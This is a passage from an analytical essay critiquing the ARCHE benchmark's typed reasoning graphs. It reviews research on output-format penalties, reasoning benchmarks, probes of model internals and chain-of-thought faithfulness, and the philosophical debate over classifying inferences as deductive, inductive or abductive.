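*LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's performance when it obeys the format from its performance regardless of whether it obeys. With the same verdicts as before, the tadpole graph scores two out of three on the first measure. On the second, the judges also assess the malformed step and would presumably accept it, so the score is three out of four. The graph's REA is two out of four. Li and colleagues report REA and the first measure but not the second, which is the one that could show whether GPT-4o's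 malformed steps contain good inferences.

Li and colleagues also put all format errors in one category. An invented label, a missing premise and a mixture of two types suggest different problems, and counting each separately would help a lot in deciding which view is right. Without those counts, we can safely conclude only that these models couldn't reliably follow ARCHE's conventions, even after a repair request that restated them, which is a weaker claim than the paper's.

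### Do strict formats make the reasoning itself worse?

A demanding format might also damage the steps that pass the check, if producing labels and codes interferes with inference. Researchers have studied this mainly with JSON, a bracketed data format that programs can read easily, and with the related formats XML and YAML.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the debate in *Let Me Speak Freely?* by reporting that format restrictions significantly lowered performance on reasoning tasks. They deliberately kept the format simple, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Kurt disputed the finding in *Say What You Mean*, published on the blog of a company that sells structured-output tools. Kurt reran the tests on the same datasets, found that structure improved the results, and attributed the original finding to prompts that were not comparable.

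Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, used matched prompts to test the effect of format on GPT-4o. They gave it eight tasks in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML, and found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. These scenarios are 24 pairs of task and format, each tested at two significance thresholds. Effects appeared in three of the pairs, and one was an improvement, with YAML raising accuracy at joining the last letters of words from 94.0 to 97.7 per cent.

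This is useful evidence against a large, universal penalty, but it has limits. GPT-4o scored about 94 per cent or more on three of the tasks in plain text, so a format had little room to help and was unlikely to add much strain. On some of the harder tasks, the statistical tests could miss big differences. For example, JSON raised the score on one set of questions about computer operations from 25 to 33 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

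In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found a more consistent loss in open-weight models. They tested six on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, and all six did worse on average when the prompt asked for structured output. Of 144 comparisons, 72 showed a significant loss and 4 a significant gain. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, showed no average loss when the prompt alone set the format.

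Lee and colleagues also measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with software that blocks any next word that would break the format. In the open-weight models, accuracy was 61.5 per cent with free text, 57.3 per cent when a format was requested, and 55.7 per cent when it was also enforced, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found that the effect of enforcement depends on training. Across 11 models, it often helped base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and often hurt models that have.

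If the same holds for ARCHE, software that prevented mispaired labels would eliminate format errors without improving the inferences. REA would still rise if the judges accepted some of the steps the check now rejects.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) is the work most relevant to a format as elaborate as ARCHE's. Fan argues that a format reduces accuracy only a little when a model has capacity to spare, but a lot when the task already strains the model. On hard competition mathematics, a long JSON template left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 89 per cent but cut Claude Haiku 4.5 from 88.7 to 52.5 and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3 to 34.3. Asking for the same information in prose reduced accuracy much less, so the length of the instructions can't be the main cause.

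Much of Haiku's loss came from the length limit, which almost half of its JSON answers hit. When Fan quadrupled the limit, Haiku recovered to 84 per cent. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and hardly improved when Fan raised it.

The penalty also grew with the complexity of the template. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3 per cent with a light template, 47.1 with a medium one and 36.3 with the heavy one. ARCHE asks for source codes, six labels, paired premises and a single root, which is heavier than the two-field formats in most of this research, so on Fan's account it should considerably lower the scores of a model already near its limit. One result weakens this account for strong models. When Fan later repeated the heavy condition, Sonnet 4.6 scored 60 and 63 per cent, down from 93 in the original batch. Fan attributes this to a change on the provider's servers, since the other conditions stayed stable,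 but the drop of about 30 points occurred with a template that should do strong models little harm.

Chang and Geng's experiment is closer in form to ARCHE because it required a graph. They took questions that each model had previously got wrong, gave the model a critique of its reasoning, and measured how often it then corrected itself. Having to draw the graph first lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's correction rate by 11.7 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 4.8. The other three models gained between 0 and 4.4 points, though two of them were tested on only 21 and 45 questions. Drawing a graph may therefore help newer models slightly.

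All of this research treats format as a matter of presentation, but ARCHE's labels are only partly that. Lee and colleagues limit their findings to formats that govern presentation, and warn against extending them to cases where the constraints encode what counts as correct. ARCHE's source codes and DOT brackets affect only presentation. But a model that labels a premise as a rule is making a claim about the argument, and ARCHE is supposed to measure how hard it is to make that claim correctly.

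The usual remedy is to let the model reason first and format afterwards. Fan recovered 80 per cent of Haiku's loss and 87 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's this way. Lee and colleagues found significant improvements in 42 of 72 comparisons and significant harm in 2. Several of the models in ARCHE already did something similar by reasoning at length before writing the graph, but one of them, DeepSeek-R1, still came second from last. Li and colleagues never had a model write out a paper's inferences in prose, as a separate task, before converting them to typed steps. Having the same judges score both versions would show how much of the lost REA is due to the notation.

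## What does a benchmark measure once every step needs a type?

Graders can check more in a typed graph than in a final answer, but a model can also lose points in more ways. Li and colleagues conclude from their ARCHE results that leading models "still lack a genuine grasp of reasoning itself". An ARCHE score also depends on how well a model reads a paper, fills gaps in an argument, names inferences and follows notation, so a low score could have several causes. Results from other kinds of benchmark that separate some of these abilities help show how much of the conclusion is justified.

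### Answers, chains, proofs and graphs

Most reasoning benchmarks mark only the final answer. This is easy and leaves little to dispute, but a model can get the right answer from a bad argument. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) try to avoid this problem with ProofGrid, 15 tasks in which models write, check and complete proofs in a very small formal language. A program marks the results, so the benchmark needs no human or model judge.

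Models with similar scores on final answers can have very different scores on proofs. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems with final answers, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 87 and 92 per cent. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, they scored 35, 49 and 94 per cent respectively. Having to write a proof is probably only part of the reason. Remembered mathematics also helps on MATH 500, where scores are close to the maximum, while ProofGrid's formulas have no subject matter to remember.

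A benchmark can also score the chain of thought. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) scored final answers and written reasoning separately for eight language models on 27 sets of abductive problems. A judge model rated the reasoning on thirteen features, such as how many of the observations it used and whether it compared hypotheses. In another part of the benchmark, the models received evidence about a cyberattack a few items at a time and named a culprit after each batch. They rarely changed their first guess, which the last answer alone would not have shown.

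An untyped chain leaves the judge to work out what each step is meant to do. In the tadpole graph, "food is scarce in ponds that take in road salt" is a guess, but without a label a reader might take it for a survey finding.

A machine-checked proof removes that doubt, because the program accepts a step only if it is a valid deduction. The program doesn't check whether the premises are true, so it would accept that trout can fly, given that all fish can. It would also reject every induction and abduction, however sensible, including Adams and Leverrier's inference to an eighth planet. A typed graph can include that inference, but then someone has to judge it.

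| What the model submits | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The model reached the right answer | How it got there |
| Untyped chain | The written steps look sound to a judge | What standard each step was meant to meet |
| Machine-checked proof | The conclusion follows from the premises | Whether the premises are true, and how the model handles inferences that aren't deductions |
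| Typed graph | Judges think each step meets the standard for its type | Whether this is the argument the source makes |

### What the types add

Leverrier's career shows why types are useful. Some years after predicting Neptune, he explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. A grader who marks only answers would mark Neptune right and Vulcan wrong, and would miss that both came from the same kind of inference. In a typed graph both are abductions, so a reader knows that either conclusion could be false even if all its premises were true. Someone who labelled the Neptune step a deduction would have overestimated how strongly the evidence supported it, even though the planet was there. A judge who applied the deductive standard would reject that step despite its true conclusion.

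Types also help to show where an argument went wrong, though an untyped graph can do part of this. If a judge rejects one arrow in an untyped graph, everyone can see which one. ProofGrid's checker likewise ignores small slips and reports the first serious error in a proof, without using Peirce's categories. What a type adds is a description of the fault. Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish three:

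- A syntax error is a slip in the writing, such as a missing semicolon or a misspelled rule name.
- A type error is a rule applied to the wrong number or form of premises, such as modus ponens (from "if A then B" and "A", infer "B") with three premises.
- A logic error is a step that uses a formula not yet established, or that reaches a different conclusion from the one written down.

An invented label such as "deduction-knowledge" resembles a syntax error, while the last step of the seawater graph has a type error in this sense. ARCHE's single category of format errors doesn't separate the two.

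Some distinctions between labels aren't worth enforcing. In *ARBOR* (2026), a system for finding failures in long chains of thought, a model labels each step by its function, such as confirming a result or restating it. A separate program uses the labels to track what the chain has established. One of the three metrics for scoring the labels treats certain pairs as interchangeable, either because the difference doesn't affect what the program does next or because choosing correctly would require more context than the nearby steps the model sees. The reference labels were inconsistent on exactly these pairs.

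By that test, ARCHE's three types are worth having, because a judge should check something different for each. The distinction between "induction-common" and "induction-case" is harder to defend. Swapping these labels between premises doesn't change whether the evidence supports the generalisation, and the output still passes the format check.

### Five abilities in one score

The tadpole graph can illustrate the abilities that a typed score combines. The failures below are invented, and any one of them could make a model lose credit for the same step.

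| Ability | A failure in the tadpole graph | A test of this ability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | The model says that tadpoles declined in all ponds, not just roadside ones | Ask which sentences support a given statement |
| Supplying missing premises | The model leaves out the rule that extra food raises tadpole numbers | Delete one premise from a finished argument and ask for it back |
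| Making a good inference | The model concludes that road salt helps tadpoles | Supply the premises and ask what follows |
| Naming the type | The model calls the generalisation from eight ponds a deduction | Supply a finished step and ask for its type |
| Obeying the notation | The model writes "deduction-knowledge" | Supply a labelled argument and ask for it in DOT |

Benchmarks that measure some of these abilities separately have found large differences between them. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tests whether models can derive facts from ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts and the relations between them. In one setting that used a medical ontology, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 formatted its output correctly 97 per cent of the time but got only 8 per cent of derivations completely right. OpenAI's o4-mini formatted its output correctly less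 often, 83 per cent of the time, but got 93 per cent of derivations completely right.

The score also depends on the unit being counted. The DeepSeek model got 53 per cent of its individual derivation steps right, which looks much better than 8 per cent. REA also counts steps, and it gives no extra credit for an argument that holds from beginning to end.

Researchers can easily test in advance whether a model understands the notation. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tests whether models can follow formal rules for how a program runs. Before the main test, each model had to match rules to plain-English descriptions, and descriptions to rules, with five options each time. Most models did almost perfectly, so their later failures probably weren't due to misreading the symbols. When models did make mistakes in matching, they mostly confused closely related rules.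 A similar test for ARCHE would ask models to match "induction-common" and the other five labels to their definitions. Li and colleagues report no such test, but it would have been useful because their main prompt doesn't define the labels.

Recognising good reasoning can also be easier than producing it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on planning experiments, weaker models could update their beliefs and tell competing hypotheses apart, but struggled to design an experiment to decide between them. The researchers then gave the models a prompt that spelled out four reasoning steps, to check whether the original instructions had been too vague. Building an ARCHE graph is almost entirely a production task, because the model has to choose the statements, write the conclusions and decide where each step ends.

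Missing premises are difficult to score in a typed graph because the model may add any premise. In some ProofGrid tasks, the model must restore a missing part of a proof, and a program can check whether the restored proof works. ARCHE has no such check on the rules that a model adds.

The ARCHE score can count a reading error as a bad inference, because the scoring software replaces a model's paraphrase with the original text where possible. If a model misreads a sentence and then reasons correctly from its misreading, the judges see the original sentence followed by a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. They would then mark the inference as wrong.

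### Labelling a paper and labelling one's own reasoning

Li and colleagues want a model to reconstruct how a paper's authors reasoned, but REA doesn't quite test this. The judges decide whether each conclusion follows from its premises, not whether the paper argues that way. A model that builds its own sound argument from the paper's statements therefore gets full marks. EC checks only that the right terms appear. Testing the reconstruction itself would require a reference to compare it with, such as the human-written proofs in the logic benchmark P-FOLIO.

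Even a perfect reconstruction would reveal little about how the model reasons when it solves a problem itself. A referee can analyse an argument they would never have thought of, and plenty of scientists make good abductions without knowing the word. To study a model's own reasoning through labels, researchers have to either ask the model to label its steps as it works or label those steps afterwards.

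*mSCoRe* (Ngo, Dernoncourt and Nguyen, 2025) tests models with multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Before choosing an answer, a model must write a series of steps, name one reasoning skill for each and say which options the step eliminates. The full list has ten skills, including deduction, induction, abduction, and analogical, temporal and moral reasoning. Ngo and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models with shorter lists and with ordinary chain of thought. The figures below are average answer accuracy over four levels of difficulty.

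| Labels required | o1, general questions | o1, social questions | o1-mini, general questions | o1-mini, social questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 49.4% | 63.7% | 51.0% |
| Deductive, inductive, abductive | 70.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% | 58.6% |
| Logical, contextual, social | 70.2% | 55.9% | 65.5% | 59.6% |
| All ten skills | 70.4% | 68.5% | 66.5% | 61.8% |

Asking for types therefore didn't hurt these models, and it seems to have helped a lot on social questions. Some of that help may be specific to the benchmark. Language models had used the same list of ten skills to write the questions and their wrong options, so including the list in the prompt may have helped the tested models rule out those options. More importantly for ARCHE, the table doesn't show whether the labels were right, only whether the answers were. A model could improve because the labels slowed it down or made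 it consider more possibilities.

Ngo and colleagues also counted the labels and found that the reference solutions used a wider mix of skills as questions became harder, while o1 continued to label most of its steps on general questions as deductive. They take this as a sign of rigid reasoning, but it could equally be a labelling habit, since almost any elimination of an option can be phrased as applying a rule to a case. Some examples in the list of skills are also poor. The one for induction, "Most technological innovations eventually benefit society", is a general statement with no observations behind it. A model that learned from this example might label a step by what the sentence sounds like rather than by how the conclusion was reached.

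Self-labelling is easier to check when each label has an exact meaning. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), models reason briefly in ordinary language and then write a list of formal steps, each labelled with one rule from a fixed set. For example, disjunctive syllogism allows a step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". A program can check whether each step fits its named rule, so there is no ambiguity about whether a label is wrong. The set contains only deductive rules, and nobody has a comparable definition of a good abduction.

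Unlike ARCHE, *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) uses "type" in the programmer's sense, meaning the kind of value a calculation takes in and gives out. The system checks whether the steps of an arithmetic solution fit together and uses the result to select answers. On school word problems, accuracy rose from 19.6 per cent to 69.8 per cent with a relaxed check and to 54.3 per cent with a strict one. Complete typing reached at most 40 to 60 per cent, which the paper attributes partly to implicit steps and common-sense jumps. The strict check presumably rejected many good solutions for this reason, and a strict pairing rule may also reject good arguments.

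Other projects add labels after the reasoning is finished or apply them to whole problems. *TRACES* (2026) gave a model finished chains of thought and let it suggest its own labels for the steps. Frequent suggestions included restating the problem, substitution and verification, which describe a step's purpose rather than its type of inference. In *TypedThinker* (2024), a model rates how useful each type of reasoning would be for a problem before solving it. *MME-Reasoning* (2025) gives every question one label. It classes Sudoku as abductive because people often try a number and see whether it works, although the puzzle can in theory be solved by deduction.

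The right label for a step depends on whether it describes the solver's behaviour or the finished argument. In Sudoku, trying a number is a kind of hypothesis, but the finished argument, "a 7 here leads to a contradiction, so this square isn't a 7", is a deduction. ARCHE's labels describe the finished argument, so they can't show how the scientists or the model came up with it.

### One dataset for each type

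If models had separate ways of deducing, generalising and explaining, researchers might be able to see them inside the model. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 40 layers. They used 250 multiple-choice problems from each of three datasets: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) for induction, and αNLI, in which the model picks the better of two explanations for a pair of observations, for abduction. The model answered 86 per cent of the 750 problems correctly.

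As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from those numbers, here the type of reasoning. At layer 32 the probe was right 100 per cent of the time, and the hidden states for the three types occupied almost completely separate regions. Researchers have often treated such results as evidence that a model represents the types differently.

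Sahoo and colleagues suspected that the probe was recognising the datasets. A probe trained to name the dataset also scored 100 per cent, as it had to, because each type has its own dataset. The probe could have identified αNLI by its two answer options per question, since the other datasets have four, but it remained nearly perfect on the rest when αNLI was removed. They also trained a classifier on the number of options alone and reported 33.3 per cent accuracy, which they describe as partial separation but is only chance level. Something probably went wrong with this check, because the number of options identifies every αNLI question, and guessing on the others should bring overall accuracy to about 67 per cent.

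For the main test, Sahoo and colleagues predicted the hidden states from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response. They subtracted these predictions and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for chance. They conclude that format explains the whole separation.

That conclusion is too strong, because the subtraction would have had this effect even if the model did have distinct modes of reasoning. Suppose that one number in the hidden state averages 10 on LogiQA, 4 on ARC-Challenge and 1 on αNLI. Subtracting each dataset's average leaves an average of zero for all three, so a linear probe has no difference in averages to detect. Because each reasoning type comes from a single dataset, this removes the gap between types whether it came from the wording of the questions or from a real difference in reasoning.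 The study gives a valuable warning that a design with one dataset per type can't tell these two explanations apart, but it doesn't show that the model has no distinct modes of reasoning.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their subtraction may have removed a real signal. They leave for future work a gentler version that would remove only the number of options and the response length. The probe also read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and the model's thinking mode was off. The probe could therefore have missed differences that develop during reasoning.

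Sahoo and colleagues also compared each written answer with short descriptions of the three types and assigned it to the most similar one. This matched the intended type 42.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent expected by chance. With this many problems, the difference is too large to be luck, but it is small, and they infer that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. This inference depends on the intended types being right. They concede that questions in ARC-Challenge may mix several types, so a model that reasoned appropriately on every question could still disagree with the dataset's labels. The comparison also used similarity between hidden states, which may miss finer differences in the reasoning.

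The last experiment tested for a causal effect. Sahoo and colleagues shifted the model's hidden states from the average for one type towards the average for another while it answered questions it had previously got wrong. The model got 40.0 per cent of them right, compared with 31.7 per cent when they shifted the states in random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one (p = 0.286), so the chosen direction wasn't significantly better. But they used at most 15 questions, on which the gap amounts to little more than one question, and an experiment this small could easily miss a real effect.

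Comparisons of accuracy have the same problem as the probe. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) collected published results from three studies that tested models on several types of reasoning. Median accuracy was 79.96 per cent for deduction, 42.5 per cent for abduction and 28.8 per cent for induction. The types came from different datasets, so these differences may not reflect how well models do each type of reasoning. The paper also advises caution because few experiments test the same models under the same conditions.

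In ARCHE, by contrast, most models did worst on deduction. The two sets of results are compatible because the benchmarks measure different things. An abductive benchmark usually has an answer key, and a plausible explanation that isn't in the key is marked wrong. In ARCHE, the model chooses which abductions to attempt, and a judge only has to find them reasonable.

A model's score can depend as much on the form of the question as on the type of reasoning. *Wiring the 'Why'* includes a test of medical diagnosis, a standard example of abduction. When models ranked a list of possible diseases, the best one placed the right disease in its top three 98.7 per cent of the time, but the best score was only 63.0 per cent when they had to name the diseases themselves.

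One remedy is to include several types of reasoning in problems of the same form. One advantage of ARCHE is that it does this, since a single introduction can contain all three types. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) does it with more control by generating artificial problems that require both induction and abduction. Models did well when the world was simple and needed only one hypothesis.

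Researchers can apply the same remedy to probes. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used probes to look for eight operations, including formula recall, deduction and arithmetic, within models' solutions to problems from the same datasets. For Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the words of each step scored 0.849, and one given only the step's position scored 0.718. The probe also did well on steps with vocabulary typical of a different operation.

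So at least some differences between reasoning steps appear inside models and aren't just differences in dataset, wording or position. But the eight operations don't include induction or abduction, and distinguishing deduction from arithmetic is different from distinguishing it from a guess. The labels came from GPT-5, which agreed with the majority of human annotators on 76 per cent of a sample, so the boundaries between categories are somewhat unclear. It is still unknown whether models have separate modes for Peirce's three types.

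### Do written steps reflect the computation?

Labels on a model's written steps are informative about its reasoning only if the steps reflect that reasoning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested whether they do for nine open models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they used the model's hidden states to measure how much probability it already gave to the correct answer. If that probability was above 0.3, they counted the model as committed to the answer. They then checked whether the written reasoning had stated the answer yet.

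The two agreed on only 61.9 per cent of steps. In the most common mismatch, 58.0 per cent of the total, the model's commitment had already stabilised but it kept writing what looked like deliberation. Results varied far more between benchmarks than between models. Llama 3.1 8B had 91 per cent agreement on explicit logic puzzles, while Qwen2.5-32B had 4 per cent on a planning task.

Early commitment isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who suspects the answer from the start may still write out the argument to check it, and most arguments state their conclusion last. To test whether the steps after commitment affected the answer, the researchers replaced the text of those steps. Final accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, so most of the steps probably had little effect. Yet the models tended to benefit most from chain of thought in the settings where agreement was lowest. Written reasoning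 can evidently help a model even when it doesn't reliably show when the model reached its answer.

For this reason, Salimi and colleagues treat the chains of thought in AbductionBench as outputs, not as records of computation. The same caution applies to self-labelling in mSCoRe. If a model has already reached an answer and then writes a step labelled "abductive", the label may describe the sentence correctly but still be wrong about how the model reached the answer. ARCHE is less exposed to this problem because the quality of an argument extracted from a paper doesn't depend on what happened inside the model that extracted it.

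### Do low scores show a lack of understanding?

Li and colleagues' pessimism has some independent support. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4, by then an old model, short problems with an observation and a possible explanation. In 108 of them the correct answer was "neither", and GPT-4 never gave it. Its answers to the abduction problems matched the key for deduction about ten points better than the key for abduction, which suggests that it often treated them as deduction problems. But the wording may have misled it, as the paper acknowledges. The problems called the explanation a "hypothesis", which in a well-known family of language tests means a statement that may follow from a premise.

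ProofGrid offers more worrying evidence because it concerns newer models and pure deduction. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write proofs with a faulty step that they would reject if shown it alone. A person with a firm grasp of an inference rule shouldn't do this often, but a model that can reject the step clearly has some competence with the rule. The problem seems to be applying the rule consistently through a long argument, which an ARCHE graph also requires, along with extra bookkeeping.

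Being able to reason is also different from being able to describe reasoning. Doctors were using abduction to make diagnoses before Peirce gave logicians an agreed name for it. People can learn rules that they can't put into words, and *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), in which some models learned rules from examples about as well as people did, raises the possibility that the same is true of models.

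AI systems have since reasoned at a very high level without Peirce's labels. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes one example, an AI-generated proof released by OpenAI that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger. Outside researchers have re-proved the faster method behind the result, and OpenAI's paper formalises the exponent in the proof checker Lean. The proof doesn't show that GPT-4o could reason well in 2025 or how the newer system would do on ARCHE, and it isn't evidence of skill at induction or abduction. But it does mean that a system can reason well without naming the type of each step, so failing to name the type is weak evidence of poor reasoning.

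The ten models did have trouble with ARCHE's conventions, which was good reason to hesitate before using them in 2025 to turn papers into typed arguments. To conclude that they didn't understand reasoning, one would want evidence that they also failed when given full definitions of the labels, and when asked only to classify finished steps. One would also want a human score, because if working scientists got 30 or 40 per cent with the same prompt and one chance to repair their graphs, nobody would conclude that they didn't understand reasoning. Li and colleagues used human annotations to check their judges but report no scores for people on the task itself.

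## Can every step be given exactly one type?

It is fair to penalize a model for mislabeling a step only if the step has a correct label. A step usually has one once someone has written out all its premises, but scientific papers leave many premises unstated, and the step's type can depend on which premises are added. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a step deductive, inductive or abductive, and so do AI researchers.

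### Wet grass

In the argument "the grass is wet, so it rained", the premise doesn't guarantee the conclusion, and the reason it supports the conclusion is unstated. The argument can become deductive, inductive or abductive, depending on what reason is added.

| Added premise | ARCHE's role for it | Role of "the grass is wet" | Type | How the argument could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the grass is wet, it has rained | deduction-rule | deduction-case | Deduction | The added premise is false, because sprinklers wet grass too |
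| On 95 of the last 100 mornings with wet grass, it had rained | induction-common | induction-case | Induction | This is one of the other mornings |
| Rain makes grass wet | abduction-knowledge | abduction-phenomenon | Abduction | Something else explains the wet grass better |

All three versions satisfy ARCHE's pairing rule. A model may write unstated premises itself, so the premise it adds can determine the type. The first and last additions are also easy to confuse because they are converses. "If the grass is wet, it has rained" makes the argument valid, while "if it has rained, the grass is wet" makes the conclusion only a reasonable guess.

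How reasonable the guess is depends on where the grass is. The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* gives rain as the best explanation in New England, but suggests that automatic sprinklers might be a better one in Arizona at the height of the dry season. The deduction is equally valid in both places, although its rule is more obviously false in Arizona.

We can't always tell which version is right from what the speaker had in mind, because someone who glances out of the window and says "it rained" may not have been thinking of any of these premises.

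### Intention, strength and form

Many textbooks define the type by what the arguer intends or believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this definition on "Dom Pérignon is a champagne; so, it is made in France". One person knows that champagne comes only from the Champagne region and takes the premise to prove the conclusion. Another thinks that any fizzy wine is champagne and takes the premise only as good evidence. By this definition, the same sentence is a deduction for the first person and an induction for the second. A defender can reply that they are making two arguments in the same words, but then Anselm's argument for the existence of God also becomes as many arguments as there are levels of confidence in it.

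In *Deductive and Inductive* (1980), Hitchcock raised two further objections. First, bold people claim more for their arguments than timid people do, and a sensible critic discounts that difference. Second, some arguers have no view about how strongly their premises support their conclusion. Hitchcock's example is a husband who tells his wife that she should help him paint the kitchen because she promised she would. He wants to persuade her and needn't have a view on whether her promise makes the conclusion certain or only probable.

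People who write scientific introductions are often in the husband's position. Their wording is also a poor guide to the type of inference. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the premises are that every day this month has been rainy and that, if so, it will probably rain today. The conclusion is that it will probably rain today. This argument is a valid deduction, even though the word "probably" suggests an induction.

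Strength is a more objective criterion. A deduction would be any step whose premises guarantee the conclusion, and an induction any step whose premises make it probable. Steps whose premises do neither are hard to classify. *The Great Divide* describes bad arguments as "in limbo" on one version of this view. Another version gives them a type by counting every argument that isn't valid as inductive.

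Neither version would suit a benchmark, because a step would stop being a deduction once a judge found that its conclusion didn't follow, and there could be no bad deductions. ARCHE's judges rejected 26 per cent of Grok 3's well-formed deductions and 63 per cent of Grok 4's, so Li and colleagues must be using some other criterion.

That leaves form, and an old formula says that deduction goes from the general to the particular and induction from the particular to the general. Hitchcock rejects it, citing Brian Skyrms's examples of deductive and inductive arguments with every combination of general and particular premises and conclusions. Other counterexamples are easy to find. "It rained on Saturday and on Sunday, so it rained on both days of the weekend" goes from particulars to a generalisation and is valid. Douven classes as inductive an argument that goes from a general statistic to one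 person: 96 per cent of Flemish students speak two languages and Louise is a Flemish student, so she speaks two languages.

ARCHE's premise roles describe form in more detail, such as a rule with a case or a phenomenon with some knowledge. But the sentences aren't marked with these roles, and "rain makes grass wet" could be a rule or a piece of knowledge depending on how the model uses it.

### Standards instead of kinds

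Hitchcock's own solution was to stop sorting arguments into deductive and inductive. He proposed that the two terms name types of validity, and that the main question about any argument is how strongly its premises support its conclusion. Logic books have a section on deductive validity and another on inductive strength. A critic picks whichever branch of logic suits the argument's apparent form, treating the arguer's intentions as a hint at best. Hitchcock credited Skyrms with a similar view.

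On this view, a step can meet one standard and fail the other, and there is no further question about which kind it is. The wet-grass argument fails the deductive standard as it stands. How well it meets the inductive standard depends on the local weather.

Perry Weddle argued that careful wording could turn every argument into a deduction, using another example about rain. When a low-pressure ridge moves down from the Gulf of Alaska, it usually rains the next day; such a ridge is moving down now; so it is likely to rain tomorrow. Weddle thought that the hedge "likely" made the conclusion follow necessarily. Hitchcock answered that a high-pressure ridge might be arriving from another direction, which would make rain very unlikely even though both premises were true. Adding a premise that nothing else will interfere makes the argument valid, but it also makes it a different argument. ARCHE's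 template for deductions, with its rule of the form "If xxxx, then yyyy", encourages models to change arguments in this way.

Govier objected in *Assessing Arguments* that Hitchcock was still defending a dichotomy, now between standards. Under his proposal, a critic still has to decide which standard is fair to a given argument. Freeman, in *Logical Form, Probability Interpretations, and the Inductive/Deductive Distinction*, named Govier as the leading sceptic about whether every argument is either deductive or inductive. Hitchcock began a rejoinder, *Deduction, Induction and Conduction*, by joking about whether Sherlock Holmes "deduces" or "induces". Peirce would probably have said that he mostly does neither, since Holmes's best-known inferences are guesses at an explanation.

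Others tried to save the distinction between kinds of argument. In *The Deductive/Inductive Distinction*, Bowles (1994) compared five ways of drawing it and preferred to call an argument deductive if someone takes its premises to support its conclusion conclusively, and inductive otherwise. This definition allows for bad deductions. It also fits typed graphs well, since a model that labels a step "deduction" is treating the premises as conclusive support. But it makes mislabelling impossible, because treating the premises that way makes the step a deduction.

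A benchmark can't detect bad deductions if it defines types by strength, or wrong labels if it defines them by attribution. Detecting both requires a criterion that depends on neither the quality of the step nor the model's opinion of it. Form is probably the best candidate, provided that someone can define the forms independently of the labels.

A step's type may also depend on whose reasoning is being labelled. Johnson (1980) claims in *Deductively-inductively* that the deductive-inductive distinction applies to acts of arguing and not to arguments. An ARCHE graph involves two such acts, the scientists' and the model's. The scientists may have offered a guess that the model presents as a proof by adding a premise.

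### Three accounts of abduction

Abduction adds a dispute of its own. Peirce, who introduced the three-way division, first defined abduction by form, as the inference from a rule and a result to a case. But in his notes for a 1903 lecture, *MS 475-476 (1903)* on the transcription site FromThePage, he wrote that defining induction and abduction through the syllogism conveys little of their real nature, except to someone who understands syllogisms very deeply. He also admitted that in an earlier paper he had been so preoccupied with induction that he confused abduction with "a particular variety of Induction". Peirce still held that the three types were absolutely different, but since he had mixed up two of them himself, annotators can hardly expect to avoid doing the same.

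In Peirce's later account, abduction is the process of forming explanatory hypotheses, and it comes at the start of an inquiry. Harry Frankfurt objected that Peirce's formula for abduction can't produce the new hypothesis, and Douven repeats the objection with approval in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One premise of the formula is that if A were true, the surprising fact C would be a matter of course. This premise already contains A, so someone must have thought of A before concluding that there is reason to suspect it is true.

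Frankfurt considered whether abduction might instead be a way of choosing which hypotheses to test, but rejected that too. In *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, Mohammadian discusses three readings of Peirce, in which abduction generates hypotheses, shows that they are probably true, or ranks them by how worthwhile they are to pursue. Mohammadian rejects the second and argues that Peirce's abduction includes the other two.

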